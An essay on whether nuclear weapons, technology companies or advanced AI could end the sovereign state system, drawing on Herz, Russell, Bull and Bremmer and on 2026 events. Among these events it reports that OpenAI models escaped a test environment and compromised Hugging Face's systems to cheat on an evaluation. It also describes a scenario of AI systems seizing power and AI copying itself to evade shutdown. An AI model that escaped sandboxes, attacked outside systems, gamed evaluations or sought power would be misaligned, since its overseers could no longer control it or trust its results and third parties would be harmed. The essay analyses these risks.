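# Collapse of the state system under advanced technology: what scenario studies assume and how plausible such breakdowns are

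## The state system, the international order and what their collapse would mean

In the state system, sovereign states divide the world among themselves and recognise no higher authority. Since the 1940s, scholars, intelligence analysts and technologists have repeatedly predicted that some new technology would end this system, or at least overturn the order among states. Nuclear weapons were an early candidate and computer networks a later one. The most recent predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can perform roughly any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

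These predictions are hard to compare because they are about different outcomes. Some are about a world government, some about a world of companies and armed groups, and some only about the decline of the United States. Comparing them requires a few definitions.

*Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt, 1994) defines a sovereign state as one that claims a single chain of authority inside its borders and recognises no higher authority outside them. In the sociologist Max Weber's older definition, a state successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. Scholars of international relations call the condition among such states anarchy, meaning only that no government stands above them, and a good deal of order can exist under it. Realists, who put the pursuit of power at the centre of politics, argue that states under anarchy have to seek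 power for their own security because nobody else will protect them (summarised in Poulshock, 2019, *The Foundations of Political Realism*).

*Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) divides sovereignty into four parts: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. A country can lose some of these and keep others, as Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) did in the 1990s, when it lacked effective authority at home but kept its recognition. Loss of control over borders, a common theme in writing on globalisation, does imply some loss of control at home. Krasner notes that a state that cannot keep illegal drugs out is unlikely to be able to stop people using them. But loss of border control is, by itself, weak evidence that outsiders have gained authority inside the country or that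 other states have stopped recognising it.

### How states displaced their rivals

Medieval Europe had no state system in this sense. Feudal lords, the Church, the emperor and weak kings held overlapping claims to the same people and places. In Spruyt's account, neither a continental empire nor a papal theocracy had much of a future by the early fourteenth century, and three newer forms were competing: territorial states such as France, city-states such as those in Italy, and city-leagues, above all the Hanseatic League of northern trading towns. The territorial state had become the dominant form by about 1650.

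The best-known explanation for the rise of the state is war. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war." *War, Trade, and State Formation* (Spruyt 2007) describes how this happened. Massed infantry and longbowmen began to beat mounted knights. Each foot soldier was cheap, but rulers needed so many, and for so much longer than the customary forty days of feudal service, that the total cost of armies rose. Siege artillery then broke the best existing fortifications, as at Constantinople in 1453, and their replacements cost even more. To pay for these, a ruler had to build an administration that could tax, or conquer new land to tax, and success at either helped pay for the next war.

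Tilly estimated that the European system had about 200 political units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, matched records of conflicts to maps of changing borders between 1490 and 1790 and found a strong link between war and the expansion of the great powers. They found little support for the cruder claim that conquest alone eliminated weak states. The matter is not settled, because Scott Abramson, whose border data they used, had earlier found that larger states were more likely to perish, and gave more weight to fertile soil and the growth of towns than to war.

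War explains why political units grew, but it explains less well why the survivors were territorial states, since city-based forms did very well at first. Spruyt argues that kings were better at keeping promises. A king could stop subjects from enjoying common benefits without paying for them, standardise coins and measures, and bind a whole territory to a treaty. A city-league had no fixed borders and no clear sovereign, so a foreign partner could not be sure for whom its envoys spoke or whether the member towns would comply. Rulers of states preferred to deal with other states, and people living under the rival forms defected to states or copied them. In a book on the same history, Spruyt denies that any of this was inevitable.

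If states arose because of the cost and scale of warfare, a technology that changes the cost and scale of force might break them up. Cederman and colleagues describe the balances among European states as vulnerable to changes in weapons. Spruyt's argument implies that replacing states would be harder, because a successor would have to control its own members and be a partner that others can trust, while competing with nearly 200 states that are used to dealing with each other.

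By convention, textbooks usually date the state system from 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. According to Krasner, the treaties had almost nothing to do with the principle now named after them, the rule against meddling in another state's domestic affairs. In his account, the jurists Christian Wolff and Emmerich de Vattel introduced that rule only in the later eighteenth century, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. *To Order the Minds of Scholars* (Schmidt 2011) traces the use of "Westphalian system" as shorthand for sovereignty and territory to the late 1960s. The state system also became worldwide later than the 1648 date suggests. By Spruyt's count, the number of independent states has grown almost fourfold since 1945, mostly as colonies became independent.

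Krasner finds that every major peace treaty since 1648 broke the sovereign state model in some way, and concludes that "there has never been some golden age for sovereignty". A forecaster who compares the present with an imagined golden age will mistake routine departures from the model for signs of collapse.

### Four kinds of breakdown

A single state can fall without bringing down the state system. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and for years afterwards no authority controlled the country, but other governments continued to treat it as a state with the same borders.

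Power can also shift among states. Scholars describe its distribution by polarity, the number of great powers. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has several. Scholars have long disagreed about which is most stable. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, a bipolar system became unipolar. The Soviet break-up and the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe also produced some two dozen new states.

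The breakdown of an international order goes further. An order consists of the rules, institutions and distribution of power among states at a given time. The victors of the First World War built one around the League of Nations, and it broke down in the 1930s. Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal from the League in 1933, Italy followed in 1937, and war began in Europe in 1939. After 1945 governments built another order around the United Nations, whose members were again sovereign states.

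The end of a state system is much rarer. In ancient China, states fought and conquered one another for centuries until 221 BC, when Qin had absorbed the rest and its king took the title of emperor. Cederman and colleagues cite China as the case where conquest left a single state, and add that Europe came close under Napoleon and Hitler. In the strict sense, collapse means an event on this scale, in which states in general lose their place as the main holders of force and authority. The Chinese case is an imperfect guide because that system was regional, while the present one is global and no global state system has ended before.

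The 2026 argument over a "rupture" shows why the distinction is needed. In *Davos 2026*, his address to the World Economic Forum on 20 January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), declared the old rules-based order finished and called the change "a rupture, not a transition". He said American dominance had helped to supply open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and ways of settling disputes, but great powers were now using tariffs, financial infrastructure and supply chains to coerce others. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *From transition to rupture*, judged the speech by far the weightiest response yet from a head of government to the crisis in the West's international relations. Not everyone accepted the diagnosis. In *A “Rupture”*, Jimmy Jean (2026), chief economist of the Canadian financial group Desjardins, found the speech's appeal for cooperation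 compelling but thought its ambiguities weakened it.

Even if Carney is right about the order, nearly every actor in the speech is still a state, and nearly every remedy depends on states: Canada is to double its defence spending, has signed a dozen trade and security deals in six months, and wants middle powers to form coalitions issue by issue. Carney mentions another kind of power only when hoping that democracies working together on AI will not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the companies that run the largest data centres. Carney expects sovereignty to rest less on rules and more on "the ability to withstand pressure", which would be harsher for small states and give governments more reason to build up their own capacity. A broken order could still make state collapse more likely indirectly, because it leaves fewer institutions through which rivals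 might restrain a dangerous technology, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Three directions of collapse

The realist Kenneth Waltz held that international systems differ only in whether their members live under anarchy or hierarchy and in how capabilities are distributed among them. Spruyt objects that the kind of unit can also change, as it did in the passage from medieval Europe to territorial states. Together, the two views roughly indicate how the state system could end.

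The state system could end with a single authority ruling over all states. Anarchy would then give way to hierarchy, as it did in China. The ruler might be a government, an alliance or whoever commands a sufficiently powerful AI. Unipolarity alone is not enough, since the United States had no equal after 1991 but other governments kept their armies and made their own laws. The boundary is blurred, however. During the Cold War the states of Eastern Europe had full legal recognition while, as Krasner notes, the Soviet Union deeply penetrated their domestic institutions. If every government but one were in that position, countries would still have flags and embassies, but the state system would exist only in law.

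The state system could end with authority passing down to a scattering of nonstate actors, such as companies, armed groups, cities, movements or networks that act across borders without being sovereign states. There would still be no world government, so anarchy would persist, but among these actors instead of states. Late medieval Europe is the closest precedent. Spruyt also sees a partial modern parallel in areas of Africa where several armed groups compete and private suppliers of force have moved in, the reverse of what happened as European states consolidated. So far this has happened inside recognised borders, which African political elites have embraced, so it counts as the failure of particular states rather than the end of the state system.

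The state system could also end with force and authority passing to machines that no government controls. In "Loss of Control", a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, AI systems try to consolidate power in 2031 and 2032, and as a result the computing power used to train AI grows faster than the earlier trend. This outcome overlaps with the others, since one dominant AI would resemble a world ruler and many competing AIs would resemble a world of nonstate actors, but it differs in that no human institution would be in command. It also has no historical precedent, so past cases cannot provide even a rough estimate of how likely it is.

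### How a scenario study works

Many of these forecasts are scenario studies, structured descriptions of several possible futures, usually without probabilities, meant to expose assumptions. Analysts begin with drivers, the forces that could push events one way or another. In the simplest design, they use the two most important and uncertain drivers as the axes of a grid, and each of the four corners is a possible future. They then write a narrative of how the world gets from the present to each one. Many studies add signposts, observable events that would suggest which future is approaching.

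CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, completed in April 2025, used morphological analysis, a more elaborate method that handles more than two dimensions. Its team listed 25 drivers that could alter major policy or investment decisions and kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. The nine included whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer leads its competitors by a year or more, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. Because these thresholds are precise, they could also help show which scenario is developing.

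Each of the nine drivers was a yes-or-no variable, which gives 512 combinations. The team checked drivers in pairs and triplets, discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. It then drafted year-by-year narratives and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. Some comments changed the endings. The arms race scenario ended in open conflict in the draft, but reviewers suggested that rival powers might instead settle into long, wary competition, and CFG wrote up both outcomes.

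CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. The team left out the possibility that powerful AI models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, saying it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This selection is a sensible way to prepare a government for trouble, but it means that the share of scenarios that end badly does not indicate how likely a bad ending is.

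A scenario is plausible if its parts fit together and each step could follow from the one before. Adding detail generally makes a scenario less probable, even though it tends to make the story easier to picture and so easier to believe. If a narrative needs all nine drivers to turn out a certain way, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so independently of the others, the chance of the whole is 0.8 to the ninth power, or about 13 per cent. The figure is higher if the drivers tend to move together, and it falls quickly if the individual outcomes are less likely. An estimate of the likelihood of collapse has to draw on something outside the narrative, such as a base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past.

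## The forecast that nuclear weapons would end the territorial state

Nuclear weapons prompted the earliest of these forecasts, one of which had a deadline that has now passed. In the dozen years after Hiroshima, physicists, philosophers and diplomats argued that states could no longer protect anyone from attack and would have to give way to some wider authority. The political scientist John Herz, a German Jew who had left Nazi Germany and settled in the United States, developed a theory to support this view.

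### Herz's hard shell

Herz (1957), in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, called the sovereign state "the basic protective unit" and wrote that its meaning and function had become doubtful. Herz thought that in the long run people accept the authority of whoever can keep them safe, so the size of political units depends on what it takes to keep an attacker out. In the Middle Ages, a castle was enough. Once siege artillery had made castles useless, only a large territory with a fortified frontier could keep attackers out, and that frontier was the "hard shell" of the modern state.

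This is close to the account of war and state-building that Tilly gave later, but Herz also drew a legal conclusion from it. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, traces the idea to the philosopher Leibniz, who defined a sovereign as a ruler who could constrain his subjects but whom no superior power could constrain. By Leibniz's practical test, a prince who had to accept a superior's garrison in his own house was not sovereign. Legal independence therefore depended on military power. Herz noted that the League of Nations had refused membership to countries that could not defend themselves, such as Liechtenstein, while the United Nations hardly considered the question.

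If a state's authority rests on keeping attackers out, anything that gets past the frontier weakens it. A blockade could starve an industrial country that depended on imports, a foreign ideology could win over citizens behind the lines, and aircraft could fly over fortresses. People had worried about attack from the air long before it was possible. Herz quoted Benjamin Franklin, who watched a balloon ascent in Paris in 1783 and asked what prince could afford enough troops to guard against ten thousand men coming down from the clouds. By 1945 these threats had weakened the state's protective shell, but nuclear weapons, in Stirk's summary, simply bypassed it. A single bomber that got through could destroy a city, and the strongest states were as exposed as the weakest.

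The comparison with gunpowder is weak in one respect. Artillery made castles indefensible but favoured larger units that could still keep an attacker out, whereas no unit smaller than the whole world could keep out hydrogen bombs. Herz could explain why the state would fail to protect its territory, but he had no working alternative to it. In his 1959 book *International Politics in the Atomic Age*, which developed the article's argument, he appealed instead to humanity's shared interest in survival.

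Herz also doubted that fear of retaliation would keep the peace. Even if both sides want to avoid a suicidal war, neither can be sure that the other will act rationally, so each has to allow for an irrational attack, then for the other side doing the same, and so on without end. Herz thought that no sane calculation was possible under these conditions. He also objected on moral grounds. Van Munster and Sylvest (2013) point out that he saw similarities between the nuclear stalemate and the concentration camp. Stirk quotes his reason, that the bomb, like Hitler's death camps, denied its victims even a minimal chance to survive by defending themselves.

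### World government or catastrophe

Herz set no date for the end of the territorial state, though others had been more definite. In March 1946 American atomic scientists published *One World or None*, a collection of essays whose contributors included Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and Leo Szilard. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan. Louis Ridenour, a radar specialist, argued that no defence would stop enough of the bombs. The proposed remedies ranged from international inspection of atomic plants, which Szilard examined, to Einstein's idea of taking armed force out of national hands.

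The United States soon offered a version of the more modest remedy. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then work out controls, with the veto intact. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

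Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Neither government trusted the other enough to accept, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Even if the plan had succeeded, states would have kept their armies, borders and laws, because the new authority would have governed only one industry.

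The philosopher Bertrand Russell had never expected much from voluntary agreement. In August 1945, according to *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47*, he was already arguing that the world should be forced into a single government and predicting that the United States would not share its atomic secrets internationally. That prediction was at best half right, because the Baruch Plan was a conditional offer to share them. That same year, Russell hoped that the next world war would leave one power strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe".

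In his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", Russell predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: the end of human life, a reversion to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or the unification of the world under a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons. The Japan Times (2016) notes that he saw world government as the only alternative to extinction or barbarism. If matters drifted, he expected the quarrel between Russia and the West to continue until Russia had a considerable store of atomic bombs, and then to become an atomic war.

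None of the three outcomes had come about by the end of 2000 (UnHerd, 2021). Between 1950 and 2000, world population grew from about 2.5 billion to about 6.1 billion, and United Nations membership rose from 60 states to 189. Eight states had nuclear weapons by 2000. American predominance in the 1990s fell short of the monopoly of the major weapons that Russell had specified, because Russia still had thousands of warheads, though a defender might give him partial credit. His mechanism also failed, since the Soviet Union had a very large stock of bombs by the 1970s and no atomic war followed.

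The escape clause does not excuse the forecast's failure either, because deterrence was foreseeable. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie had argued that the chief purpose of armed forces would from then on be to avert wars. How badly Russell did depends on how much probability the clause left for other outcomes. If it left 5 per cent, someone who had put the chance at 50 per cent gave ten times as much probability to what happened. That counts heavily against Russell, although a single outcome cannot show whether the true chance of disaster or world government was 50 per cent or 5 per cent.

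### Why the territorial state survived

In *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) took back part of his earlier argument. The editors of *Polity*, which published the essay, presented it as a handsome retraction and suggested that others who expected the nation-state to die might be "wishfully hoping".

Herz was more hesitant than his editors suggested. He called the earlier article somewhat rash and saw signs of a "new territoriality". One sign was that intercontinental missiles, which could be launched from home, had made foreign bases less important. In the 1950s, the superpowers' garrisons on allied soil had seemed to him to mark a new kind of territory made up of two blocs. But Stirk shows that Herz ended the essay gloomily, saying it was almost too late for the new territoriality and that the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos", not a government above states. In another essay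 of the same year, he described many of the newly independent countries as synthetic and nonviable.

Most of those countries still exist, as do the older states, and deterrence is one reason. A government that cannot stop an attack can still make it ruinous for the attacker, and from 1960 the United States kept missiles on submarines that an attacker was unlikely to find in a surprise strike. Citizens kept paying taxes to governments that protected them by threatening retaliation rather than by keeping attackers out. Many realists concluded that nuclear weapons had made states safer. Stirk cites Robert Jervis, who judged the effect equivalent to defence having the advantage over attack, and John Mearsheimer, who thought the superpowers would probably have feared each other more without the bomb. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, finds it paradoxical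 that nuclear governments present the weapons as guarantors of national survival when that survival depends on a threat of annihilation.

Territorial states survived partly because people obey them for reasons other than protection from foreign attack, and Herz's premise had left those reasons out. He later observed that welfare had helped make the Western state legitimate, and that population growth and the move to cities had made people in poorer countries dependent on the state too.

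Nationalism also worked against larger units. Neither Cold War bloc merged into a single state. China broke with the Soviet Union, and France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, argue that war has not consistently produced larger states in modern history. The average independent state grew during the nineteenth century and shrank during the twentieth, as national movements broke up empires.

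Decolonisation created many new states in the years when Herz expected the territorial state to decline. Membership of the United Nations rose from 82 at the end of 1957 to 126 at the end of 1968. Few of the new members could have resisted a great power, so a hard shell of defences cannot explain why they survived. Their survival owed more to recognition by other governments, a growing refusal to accept conquest, and each superpower's wish to keep the other out. Liechtenstein, which the League of Nations had considered too small to admit, joined the United Nations in 1990.

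The bomb spread slowly. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, two or three times as many as had it in 2000. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in 1968, and superpower guarantees to allies helped limit the spread. The way bombs are produced probably mattered at least as much for the state system. Bomb material comes from reactors or enrichment plants on a scale that, in practice, only governments have built for the purpose, so nuclear weapons did not strengthen the companies, cities or rebel movements that might have competed with states. A destructive technology that private actors could own would not favor states in this way.

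### Whether only the timing was wrong

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the early forecasters deserve more credit. He calls their position "nuclear one-worldism", and the syllabus of his course, *Nuclear Weapons and World Politics* (2021), lists Herz's 1957 article first under that heading. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, warns that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for civilisation and a large one might make humanity extinct. In his view, the bomb made the state's way of protecting people obsolete, however long peace lasts. The forecasters would then have been right about the danger but have underestimated how long an unsafe arrangement can last.

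The absence of nuclear war between 1945 and 2000 is evidence against a high yearly risk, but it is consistent with either a small risk or none. If the chance of nuclear war were 5 per cent a year, the world would have had about a 6 per cent chance of avoiding one over that period. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 58 per cent, but the chance of avoiding one for two centuries would be only 13 per cent.

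Experts have not become calmer about nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones (2025) describes the human condition under them as an emergency in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest ever, compared with 12 minutes in the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis. The clock reflects the judgement of a panel that now also considers climate change and AI, so its setting is evidence of expert alarm and only indirectly of the risk of nuclear war.

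Deudney disagrees with many of the early forecasters about the remedy. He proposes that states bind one another with increasingly authoritative restraints while reducing their nuclear forces and making them slower to use. He does not want a world state built like a national one, with authority and armed force concentrated at the centre.

The historian Campbell Craig agrees about the danger but rejects Deudney's solution. He argues that only an authoritative world government could assure every state that the problem was solved. Illiberal nuclear powers would refuse Deudney's system, in his view, because they would see it as a Pax Americana, an order run by and for the United States. He finds that they refused for the same reason during the Cold War, and the Baruch Plan is consistent with his argument. Craig also argues that the action needed to end the danger of nuclear war could make such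 a war more likely.

Deudney and Craig argue about what states ought to do, but neither gives much reason to expect that states will do it. Herz had the same difficulty in 1957. He showed that the state could not protect its people and inferred that it would decline, but an institution that fails at its main task can survive for a long time if nothing else does the task better. Even a nuclear war might not prove him right, because survivors could well live under damaged and more brutal states. His claim is much stronger as a warning about the danger than as a forecast. "Wrong only about timing" is a weak defence of the forecast, because once it has no deadline, no number of years without a collapse can count as a failure.

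### Whether nuclear theory carries over to AI

The political scientist Nathan Sears extended the argument to all human-made threats to humanity, including AI. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* argues that the "forces of destruction", the material means of killing available in a given period, determine whether war and the balance of power can still keep people safe, and whether a system of nation-states under anarchy is still workable. Sears thought it no longer was. He called the new condition survival interdependence, meaning that each state's survival depends increasingly on what other states do, whether or not states recognise it.

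According to the abstract of Sears's dissertation in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, whether states act on existential threats depends on whether the great powers are in consensus or in rivalry. Sears therefore did not assume that states would adapt. His account improves on Herz's by including a political step between the danger and the response.

In *We're all going to die?* (2026), Seva Gunitsky, who served on Sears's dissertation committee, doubts that eighty years of nuclear theory can explain a threat from AI. Deterrence requires the capacity to hurt. Nuclear weapons pierced the hard shell of the territorial state and turned every country into a hostage, which made the threat of retaliation work. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, has no territory, population or cities to hold hostage, and no domestic audience that would punish it for a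 disaster.

Gunitsky argues that threatening to switch off an AI system deters it only if it anticipates punishment and values its own continuity. He points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a closed testing environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. At least some of those models do not seem to have anticipated any punishment. A system that can copy itself to another server may also lose little if one machine is switched off.

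The argument is persuasive for an AI that acts on its own, although Gunitsky goes a little too far in saying that such a system has no industrial base. At least at first, it would need data centres and electricity, which have physical locations. The argument does not apply to AI that a government controls, since that government still has cities to lose, and deterrence between such governments is a separate problem. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, raises a different objection to the nuclear comparison. It says that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is misleading and could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

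Gunitsky finds a better match in the study of civil-military relations. A civilian government has to arm people who could overthrow it, and the abilities that make an army useful also make a coup possible. Rulers who fear their officers promote the loyal over the competent, split up the chain of command and restrict communication between units. This makes their armies worse at fighting but less likely to seize power. Gunitsky compares this with sandboxes and other safety measures, which keep an AI under control by limiting what it can do.

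Coups are a poor guide to what would happen to the state system if control of an AI failed. Officers who seize power usually keep the country's borders and its seat at the United Nations because they want the state for themselves, whereas an AI that escaped control might have no use for a state.

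## The claim that companies will share or take over the authority of states

In practice only governments built nuclear weapons, so the bomb gave companies no power of their own. But private companies train the most capable AI models and own most of the data centres that run them, and some writers conclude that these companies are becoming authorities alongside states, or even in place of them. A book published in 1977 offers the clearest test of that claim.

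### Bull's new medievalism

*The Anarchical Society*, by the Australian scholar Hedley Bull, distinguishes a system of states, whose members deal with one another, from a society of states, whose members also accept common rules and institutions. Bull thought the society of states kept a fair amount of order without a world government, and he called his argument an implicit defence of the states system. He was therefore not a neutral judge of the system, but he did describe what its decline would look like.

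Bull considered a "new medievalism" as one alternative to the state system. It would be a secular version of the overlapping authorities of medieval Europe, where nobody was supreme over a given territory and its people. In his modern example, the British government shares its authority with governments in Scotland and Wales, with Brussels, and with world bodies in New York and Geneva. The arrangement becomes medieval only when someone living in Glasgow can no longer tell which authority comes first. Governments share tasks with other bodies all the time, but Bull required sharing on such a scale that the concept of sovereignty no longer applied. He did not find the prospect attractive, because he thought medieval Europe had been more violent than the modern state system.

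Bull examined five possible signs that the world was heading this way. One was regional integration, above all in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. If its members merged completely, they would form a larger state, and if they stopped well short of that, they would remain sovereign. Only a long intermediate period, with real doubt about who held final authority, would be a sign that the state system was giving way. Bull reasoned similarly about the disintegration of states. Separatists in Quebec or the Basque Country wanted states of their own, so their success would add members to the system, as Bangladesh's secession did in 1971.

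Another sign was private international violence, such as the hijackings and raids of the 1970s. Most of the groups responsible wanted to found a state or take one over. Bull thought it more significant that many governments accepted their violence as legitimate, because this weakened states' claim that only they may use force across borders.

Bull also considered transnational organisations, including multinational companies. He drew on the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had pointed out that such organisations need access to territory, which governments control. As more companies want access, governments can demand more in return. The last sign Bull considered was the technological unification of the world. He accepted that better communications brought societies into closer contact, but thought this contact gave them more to quarrel about and did not create a common outlook.

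Bull concluded that these trends were awkward for anyone who thought that only states mattered, but that none showed the state system giving way. Europe's state system had contained similar oddities throughout its history. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) stresses that this judgement was provisional and that Bull repeatedly limited it to "the present time". In a chapter of Telò's *European Union and New Regionalism*, Andrew Gamble returned to the new medievalism after the Cold War, when globalisation seemed to be eroding governments' power over their economies while regional blocs were growing.

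Under his own test, Bull would clearly have been wrong about the state system if some other body could regularly overrule governments on matters they cared about, or if citizens no longer put their government's claims first. He did not count mergers or break-ups of states as failures of the system. A critic could complain that this makes his claim almost impossible to refute, but a world with fewer or more states is still a world of states.

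### Bremmer's technopolar world

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks technology companies are beginning to pass a test of this kind. His essay "The Technopolar Moment" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2021. The word "technopolar" is modelled on "unipolar" and "bipolar", and Bremmer (2021) explained in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* that it means big technology companies are increasingly geopolitical actors themselves.

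Bremmer, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, traces the power of technology companies to two sources. They design the digital spaces where people spend more and more of their lives, and their algorithms influence what people see, believe and do there. They also supply services that governments need to function, such as cloud computing, payment systems and, increasingly, national security. Bremmer calls this power sovereignty over cyberspace. His main example is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter removed President Donald Trump from their platforms while Congress and the courts did little. He also credits Microsoft, rather than any US agency, with first discovering the Russian hackers who had broken into government networks in 2020. The security company FireEye, which was also private, actually found them first.

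"Sovereignty" is a loose word for the power of platforms, because a platform's rules bind only its users and its heaviest penalty is to exclude them. Trump remained commander-in-chief for two weeks after platforms suspended his accounts in January 2021. In January 2025, days after he returned to office, Facebook's parent company Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the ban.

Bremmer sorted the companies into three types by what they wanted and matched each with a possible future. Globalists such as Apple wanted governments to leave them alone so that they could sell everywhere. In their future, they might displace governments as the main authorities over a single digital world. National champions served the interests of their home state, and would benefit if states reasserted control over a divided cyberspace in a technological cold war. Techno-utopians, led by charismatic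 founders, hoped to hasten the decline of states and take over their responsibilities. In their future, state dominance in general might give way to an order led by technology firms. Only this last future would be a collapse of the state system, and Bremmer doubted that it was near, noting that companies exist because of state-made law and that their servers and staff are on territory governed by states.

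In May 2025 Bremmer revised his argument in "The Technopolar Paradox". In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he says that the trends of 2021 have accelerated but that reality has turned out messier. Governments fought back with export bans, industrial subsidies and new European laws on digital markets, and the globalist companies suffered as world trade fragmented. The techno-utopians, who had once hoped to escape the state, now tried to capture it because AI and other frontier technologies need state support to grow. Bremmer's chief example was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Bremmer now foresaw a hybrid world with two poles, an America where a few technology leaders shape public policy and a China where companies serve the Communist Party, with everyone else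 caught in between.

The 2025 essay describes a danger to democracy, which may well be the more urgent problem, but it gives less support than the 2021 essay to the idea that authority is leaving states. A state keeps its authority when billionaires capture its government, and they would have good reason to keep that government strong. Musk's influence also proved easy to lose. He left his government post within three weeks of the essay's publication, and in early June, after he and Trump had quarrelled in public, Trump threatened to cancel his companies' federal contracts.

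Bremmer's strongest example of private power comes from the war in Ukraine. Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online in 2022 with its Starlink satellites, but when Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea to attack Russian ships with sea drones, Musk refused. According to Bremmer, even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Musk has since said that US sanctions barred him from providing service there without the government's approval. If so, the decision was not entirely his, but a private citizen still had a veto over a military operation. The US government responded by buying the service, and by June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract for Starlink in Ukraine. Such a contract gives the government more say over how the system is used, although it still depends on SpaceX to provide it.

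### Bull's signs among the AI companies

The AI companies of 2025 and 2026 have had little visible effect on most of Bull's signs. No state has broken up because of them. If anything, dependence on them has encouraged regional integration. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package covering chips, AI and cloud computing (William Fry, *Chips Are Down*, 2026). The package is an attempt by states to regain control by acting together, and the member governments have to agree to it.

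Private violence is harder to judge. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's software attacked another company without any government's permission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls the hack inadvertent and reports OpenAI's admission that it could have reacted sooner. Bull had in mind groups that claimed a right to use force, and OpenAI claimed none, so the episode is stronger evidence of poor control of AI than of a new kind of private war.

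Governments are increasingly dividing AI along national borders, which is evidence against technological unification. A dispute in June 2026 showed this clearly. It is also the best available test of Bull's remaining sign, the power of transnational organisations.

### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already had a poor relationship with the US government. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also reportedly resisted requests to voluntarily withdraw the company's newest public model, Fable 5, from the market.

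At 5.21 pm on 12 June, the US government moved from requests to an export control order, which barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the concern was a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and said the examples it had seen turned up only minor, known software flaws that rival models could also find. Anthropic obeyed the order the same day, although it considered the decision mistaken and unfairly made.

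Two weeks later the government let more than 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the controls on 30 June. In return for better relations, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release.

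Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its last funding round, more than the yearly output of most countries, yet it withdrew its best product worldwide because of one letter from the government. It disputed the government's reasons and procedure but accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models. Huntington's argument about access applies especially strongly to Anthropic, because it needs American territory for its headquarters as well as its customers, and it was preparing to sell shares on an American stock exchange.

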